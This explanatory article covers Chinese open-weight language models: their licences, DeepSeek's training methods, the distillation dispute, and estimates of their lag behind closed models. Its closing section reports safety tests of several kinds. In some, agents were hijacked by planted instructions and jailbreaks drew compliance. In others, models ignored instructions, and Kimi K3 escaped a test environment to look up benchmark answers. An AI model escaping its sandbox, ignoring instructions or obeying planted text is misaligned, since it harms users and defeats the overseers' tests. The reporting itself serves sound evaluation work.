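# Chinese open-weight AI models: the gap to the frontier and the dispute over their spread

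## The releases and how they were built

Chinese open-weight models are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code, which companies in China publish for anyone to download. The best known come from DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer; the online retailer Alibaba, which makes Qwen; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Z.ai, which makes GLM. Since late 2024 the strongest have come within months of the best American models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer only as a service. American officials, companies and researchers have argued ever since about how Chinese developers did this with fewer advanced chips, whether export controls on those chips still work, and whether models this capable should circulate freely.

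### Weights, licences and the word "open"

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it by further training. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's own service or a licensed host. "Open source" is a stricter term that also requires releasing the training data and code, so that an outsider could rebuild the model from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, releases its Olmo models that way, but the Chinese companies generally do not. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that the model is not truly open source without its training data. The same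 is true of Qwen, Kimi and GLM, although their makers and the press often call them open source.

Moonshot's licences have become stricter as its models have improved. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT text with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The programmer Simon Willison compared it with the July 2026 licence for Kimi K3, which requires a company that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot AI's download page for the next model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, names a separate custom licence, which also limits large hosting businesses.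 A university or a hospital can still run these models in-house if it has the hardware, though K3's weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes.

### From Llama to Kimi

For most of 2023 and 2024 the leading open-weight models were Meta's Llama family, whose largest version, with 405 billion parameters, came out in July 2024. Five months later DeepSeek published V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that V3 outperformed the other open models and did about as well as two leading closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. Meta released its next family, Llama 4, that April to a lukewarm response, and postponed the largest model. After that, the lead among open-weight models passed mostly from one Chinese company to another.

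| Date | Model | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (service on 16 July, weights on 27 July) | Moonshot AI |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (service on 23 October, weights on 4 November) | Moonshot AI |

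When K3.1 Pro appeared, Franzen expected it to become the top open-weight model as soon as Moonshot posted the weights (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). It had already scored higher than the latest models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### Why DeepSeek V3 was cheap, and what $5.6 million leaves out

Much of V3's efficiency comes from its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, about one in eighteen, are active for any one token. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token.

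The selection happens separately for each token, inside most of the model's layers. Each of these layers contains one shared block of parameters, which processes every token, and 256 other blocks, called "routed experts". A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *u*, and each expert *i* has its own list, *eᵢ*. A small component called the router computes a score between 0 and 1 for how well the two lists match, *sᵢ* = sigmoid(*u* · *eᵢ*). The router then activates only 8 of the 256 experts, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. The layer's output is the sum of *u*, the shared block's result and the eight experts' results, with each expert's result weighted by its score divided by the sum of the eight scores.

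The router can end up sending nearly everything to a few experts. The rest then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek addressed this by adding a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The correction affects which experts are chosen but not how their results are weighted, so the model avoids most of the loss in quality that older balancing methods cause.

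Llama's largest model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, so V3 needs roughly an eleventh of the arithmetic per token. V3's design saves no memory, since all 671 billion parameters still have to be held on the chips. To save memory, DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, half the size of the usual 16-bit ones. It also scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data travelled between them, because the chip it used, Nvidia's H800, was a version for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, who heads the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia's technical support had improved DeepSeek's use of the H800.

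The widely quoted price of DeepSeek's V3, $5.576 million, is its training time in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Each trillion tokens of training text took 180,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text that the model can take in at once added 119,000, and the final tuning added 5,000, bringing the total to 2.788 million.

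An outside calculation supports DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses ordinary scaling formulas, which predict training compute from a model's size and data, and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's shape. So V3 was cheap to train for reasons other engineers understood, and explaining the reported run doesn't require a secret method or more chips than DeepSeek listed.

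The $5.576 million price given for DeepSeek's V3 covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek's researchers state that it excludes their earlier research and their trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Because it is calculated from hourly chip rent, it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the Allen Institute's latest model, cites V3's price as an example of reducing a model's cost to a single figure, then gives a fuller account of a comparable project, the institute's own. At $2 per chip-hour, that project would cost $2.75 million. It involved about 47 days of pre-training and repeated experiments to find workable settings for the later stages. One tuning sweep needed 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative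 AI* repeats the claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. That ratio is meaningful only if the other figure is also the rent for one final run, which American companies rarely publish.

### Learning from checked answers

V3 gave DeepSeek an inexpensive base. What drew the world's attention a month later was R1, and the method behind it, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that *Nature* later published, describe first a stripped-down experiment, R1-Zero, which started from V3's base model and used no worked solutions at all. Each training step went like this:

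1. The software draws 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a definite result or programming problems with test cases.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, every one up to 32,768 tokens long (later 65,536).
3. The program scores each attempt on whether the final answer is right and whether the text follows a set format. It does not judge the reasoning.
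4. The software compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same question. Its "advantage" is *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the attempt's score.
5. Training shifts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so, within limits on how far one step can move the model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the format score, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rare successes therefore have a large influence on training. The model learns nothing from a question that it always or never solves. Comparing attempts within the group also saves money, because the older standard method needs a second model of similar size to estimate how good each attempt is. DeepSeek also avoided using a model as the judge,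 because over a long training run the model in training tends to find wrong answers that the judge rates highly.

R1 became famous for its performance on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. As the model increasingly went back over its own work, its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

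V3's training data runs to July 2024, some months after the 2024 contest, so R1-Zero could have seen the problems before. DeepSeek filtered out test questions, but Guo and colleagues concede that the filter cannot catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, against 43.2% for the ordinary chat version of V3, so memorised problems are not a good explanation for the gain.

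R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek started again, first training on a few thousand readable examples and then running reinforcement learning. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks, and retrained the base model on the whole set. A second round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first step but finished at 79.8%, level with the 79.2% of OpenAI's o1. The whole procedure, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 5% of the cost of training V3, the base model, which the $294,000 does not include.

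Developers have since put more of their computing into post-training, meaning everything after the first long pass over ordinary text. It took less than 0.2% of V3's computing and around 5% of R1's. Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor in post-training but has the same underlying model, K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, activates 16 of its 896 routed experts at a time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts the new version's active parameters at about 104 billion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company added substantially more post-training compute, which it used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once. The score on the company's internal test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi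 K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also cut hacking data before it released the weights.

### Learning from other companies' models

Post-training is also where another developer's model can help most. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term once referred only to training a model to match another's whole probability distribution over possible outputs. Today developers mostly collect a stronger model's answers and train their own to predict them. Every large developer does this with its own models. DeepSeek used an R1-series model to help teach V3's chat version to reason, and it used the 800,000 samples described above to train small Qwen and Llama models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its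 terms of use, since both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build rival systems.

Chinese researchers have publicly described some of their distillation of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents for a report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans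 to train a small model to coordinate other AI agents. Reuters also found companies automating distillation, and a policy package in which eight government agencies encouraged its use in manufacturing but did not tell anyone to distil American models. These findings establish that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have trained models on the output of American ones. However, the named papers concern small models or modest datasets, and none of them shows how a flagship model was built.

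Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add such material during the last phase of pre-training.

American companies have made the larger claims. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House China committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, as Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese developer. In June Anthropic attributed a further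 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June, to Alibaba.

Anthropic gave fairly specific grounds for naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It matched network addresses and account data, traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, found that details in Moonshot's requests fitted the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's activity against the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within a day. Outsiders still cannot check the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that is itself alarmed by the practice, labels them "provider-reported allegations" and not independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and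 campaigns for export controls, and it says in its post that the findings support those controls.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba, which was also accused, did not answer Reuters. At a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

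Even if every accusation of distillation is true, it is unclear how much of the catch-up distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security takes a position between the two, writing that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Benchmark scores cannot settle the question, as SCSP acknowledges, because a model that learned from Claude may score the same as one that did not.

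Distillation on this scale cannot replace pre-training. If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges had run to 5,355 tokens, the average length in R1's post-training set of 800,000 samples, they would total some 154 billion tokens, about 1% of V3's pre-training data. The amounts are much larger relative to post-training data. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek amount to less than a fifth of R1's set, those attributed to MiniMax to sixteen times its size, and those attributed to Alibaba to thirty-six times. Not every exchange becomes a training example, but the volume would be enough to matter for MiniMax and Alibaba. Whatever Alibaba took in the spring of 2026 came too late to be used in Qwen3, which was by then a year old.

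How much a teacher model helps also depends on the skill. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from training on checked answers, without a teacher's solutions. Its base model had learned something from OpenAI answers on the web, and Guo and colleagues say that such reasoning text helped it produce the plausible first attempts that reinforcement learning depends on, but anyone who trains on web pages gets the same benefit. Long coding jobs and the use of software tools are harder to turn into checkable exercises, so a strong teacher probably saves more work there. Anthropic says most of the traffic was also aimed at those skills.

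*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post sceptical of the American claims, accepts that training on a stronger model's outputs is an efficient way to get reasoning started. But it argues that these outputs are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not do great harm. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects the loss to cause only a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot, which lack the data that companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance gather from their own products. The evidence fits this view better than Washington's, at least for the models up to R1. It is less clear for the coding agents of 2026, where distillation may have contributed a lot if Anthropic's figures are accurate.

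Followers can replicate a leader's ideas once they are known to work, as well as copying its models' outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that companies with little computing power invent more than those with a lot, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and R1 arrived four months later. For developers who do train on another model's outputs, Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, which removes the need to query Claude or GPT. American developers use them too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling.

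## How far behind the models are

Estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight models between a few weeks and ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary partly because each new release immediately changes the lag. But analysts have also disagreed by a factor of three or four about a single model soon after its release, because they used different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

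### From scores to months

To measure the gap, analysts pick a score on a test, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and count the time between their release dates. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, reached new levels on several tests. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same levels on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later. To avoid relying on one lucky score, analysts repeat this at many levels (every five percentage points, say) and on many tests.

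The 4.3 months is a backward-looking lag, the age of the closed model that R1 matched when R1 came out. A forward-looking lag is the time until open-weight models match today's best closed model, so it has to be forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags for Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 scored between two OpenAI models from February and March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. By extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to a limited group in April 2026, in March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14.

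China's lag behind the US and the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones are separate measures, though people tend to treat them as the same. They mostly coincide because the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, but Llama was American and open, and Alibaba has kept some of its larger Qwen models closed. The two lags can differ even for a single model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Moonshot began serving its model 52 days after that release, which is China's lag behind the US, and published the weights 64 days after it, which is the lag of open weights behind closed models.

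### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

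*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)).

A model's odds of success on a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are exp(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full record of which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the published scores use a stretched scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. A lead of *d* points therefore multiplies the odds on any given task by 10^(*d*/400).

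GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times (10^1.15) V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. Whole-benchmark scores differ less than this because every benchmark contains tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither solves.

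| Test (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
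| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only about two months.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that the first three tests in the table produce nearly all of the difference. They note that CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest, that PortBench is CAISI's own private test, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They also criticise the simple program used to run the models, which gave them basic tools and a fixed budget of text. Developers train their models to work inside fuller software such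 as Claude Code, where the models might perform much better.

CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not select any of them based on results. Three tests may dominate the result because GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on four of the other six, which leaves almost no room for a lead to show. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 probably matters little, since the public leaderboard's figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are also about six points higher than CAISI's. The complaint about the working set-up is stronger, but Brand and Lambert don't show that a better one would help V4 more than GPT-5.5. They also disagree about how close open models are to closed ones in real use, with Brand putting them closer.

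An earlier evaluation shows much the same pattern. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model. It scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, but solved only 40% of the tasks in the hacking test Cybench, against GPT-5's 73.5%. The weakness on long, practical tasks therefore predates V4 and also appears on a public test.

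### The other estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines published benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles CAISI's but uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task. The index can therefore rate a model that has scores on only some of the benchmarks.

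In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026 it found a lag of four months, but that figure depends heavily on a lenient rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. To allow for noise, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raises the lag to six months.

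Comparing countries instead, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average gap between open and closed models is smaller, partly because of Meta's Llama 3.1, which matched the best closed model when it came out in July 2024. Llama is American, so it did not reduce the Chinese average.

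Two other estimates use different metrics. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

| Estimate | Date | Comparison and measure | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open–closed, ECI, average since 2023 | 3 months |
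| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | China–US, ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro, CAISI's own tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro, tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open–closed, ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026, before Kimi K3 | Open–closed, 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
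| Same comparison | 2026, before Kimi K3 | Open–closed, 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open–closed, METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 93 days |

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking skills alone.

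### Why the estimates disagree

The comparison of 17 benchmarks used one method throughout, and the lag was still nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The most likely reason is that developers train towards public tests, either by letting the questions into their training data or by using very similar exercises. American developers do this too, but Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that Chinese developers do it slightly more because their reputation depends on appearing to be right behind the leaders. He says open-weight models are very far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their standing to overfitting, because they also do well on many obscure tests that nobody had reason to train for.

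Faulty hosting may account for some of the lag on private tests. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's service, so they often use other companies that host the model and promise not to keep the data. Those hosts sometimes run the model with unnoticed faults that lower its scores. But this cannot explain the eight-month lag CAISI found, because CAISI ran V4's weights on its own rented chips and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

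The measured gap depends at least as much on the mix of skills tested. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building web pages). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Artificial Analysis's widely used Intelligence Index supports his estimate. scaling01 calculates that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, less than a third of its lag on the ECI.

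But agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was similarly skewed, with 24 tests of vision or agent skills and none of advanced mathematics or long documents. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 was close to the frontier for building websites and for many everyday coding jobs, so "weeks" is a fair description of its lag on those tasks, but not of its lag overall.

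### Whether the gap is narrowing

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. In the second era, that of reasoning models, an updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third and current era, that of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Catching up took about twice as long in the first era as in the second, so they conclude that the time needed halves with each era.

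The result rests on only three eras and depends on what counts as catching up. The original R1 had reached several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months, but it fell 12 points short on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, so they didn't count R1 as having caught up until its update in May 2025. If the original R1 counts, the lag has not shrunk since. Choosing GLM-5.2 over Kimi K2.6 as the model that caught up in the latest era also changes the result from a halving of the lag to a fall of less than a third. The method also measures the time taken to match the first model of each era, which is no longer the frontier by the time it is matched. When Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

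Most of the evidence up to the spring of 2026 suggests a flat or slowly growing lag. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, although the uncertainty in the first figure is wide enough to cover the change. Brand and Lambert read the ECI as showing that the lag has stayed between three and seven months since R1. Mozilla's data suggest instead that the lag is shrinking, with the task length of open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. At those rates open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

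Kimi K3 did not clearly narrow the gap. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi points out that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3.1 Pro is better evidence of narrowing. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out, R1 was 130, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. K3.1 Pro also outscored Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had rated almost equal to Mythos Preview. It did so more than four months before scaling01 had forecast that a Chinese model would reach that level. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast used the ECI and Raschka used another index, but it makes the 11-month estimate look too long.

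The lag also grows after release day until a stronger open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro's rose from 64 days at release to 93 by 3 December. The gap in points can change even faster. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December, after new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had been about 13 points in the spring of 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored DeepSeek's V3 at 22 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35. The tests in the index have changed since then, so the 2025 and December gaps are not strictly comparable, but anyone who measured only in October would have missed that the sharp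 narrowing lasted just a few weeks.

### Faster progress and unreleased models

A constant lag in time can mean a growing gap in capability if the frontier starts to improve faster. At any steady rate of improvement, the gap is that rate multiplied by the lag. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A four-month lag is a gap of 2 points at the slower rate and 4.7 points at the faster one.

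The same arithmetic suggests that Epoch AI's headline figure of four months understates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points for the same period. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to advance that far, which is closer to the six months from the stricter rule.

The length of task that frontier models can handle, as measured by METR, doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight one can. If the doubling time were four months, scaling01's figure for software work, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long.

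All these estimates also measure the lag from when a closed model becomes public (or, for Mythos Preview, reaches its first outside users), although its developer may have been using it for months. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Outside partners got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, on 9 June. The true lag of an open-weight model that matches Fable 5 is therefore up to 105 days longer than the release dates suggest. Epoch AI says its own estimate is probably too low, both because of unreleased models and because of weaker results on private tests.

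Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the two countries' release delays matters when comparing them. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the US could add about a month. Long delays are also not new. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they put the wait between Mythos and Fable 5 at about 114 days. Published lags were probably too short in 2023 as well, and by a larger margin than now. Unreleased models are therefore a reason to add some months to every estimate, but not evidence that the gap has recently grown.

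## What safety tests found, and what open release changes

Safety tests of Chinese models have examined whether an outsider can hijack a model by planting instructions in the material it reads, whether the model refuses harmful requests, and how much it could help an attacker if it didn't refuse. Open weights matter much less for hijacking than for misuse, because someone who plans to misuse a model wants to remove its protections, while a company whose AI agent might be hijacked wants to keep them.

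### Hijacking and political content

An AI agent that handles someone's email also reads messages from strangers, which can contain instructions meant to hijack it. In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

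GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later. CAISI gave it a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which worked. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This test covered only one malicious task and one kind of planted material, so the ranking is tentative. Still, GLM-5.2's results suggest that weakness to hijacking depends on how a developer trains its model, and that publishing the weights doesn't cause it.

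Some models also depart from their instructions without an attacker prompting them. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Constantin reports that Kimi K3 got out of a closed test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

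CAISI's 2025 evaluation also covered political content, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The evaluation had a political purpose too, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2 includes results that favour the Chinese model, which makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's measurements as advocacy.

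### Whether the models refuse

In the same 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

With GLM-5.2, the result depended on how CAISI phrased the task. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose and required it to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, over up to 300 turns. GLM-5.2 never refused these. Security engineers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that relies on stated intent to tell them from attackers will also help attackers who don't state theirs.

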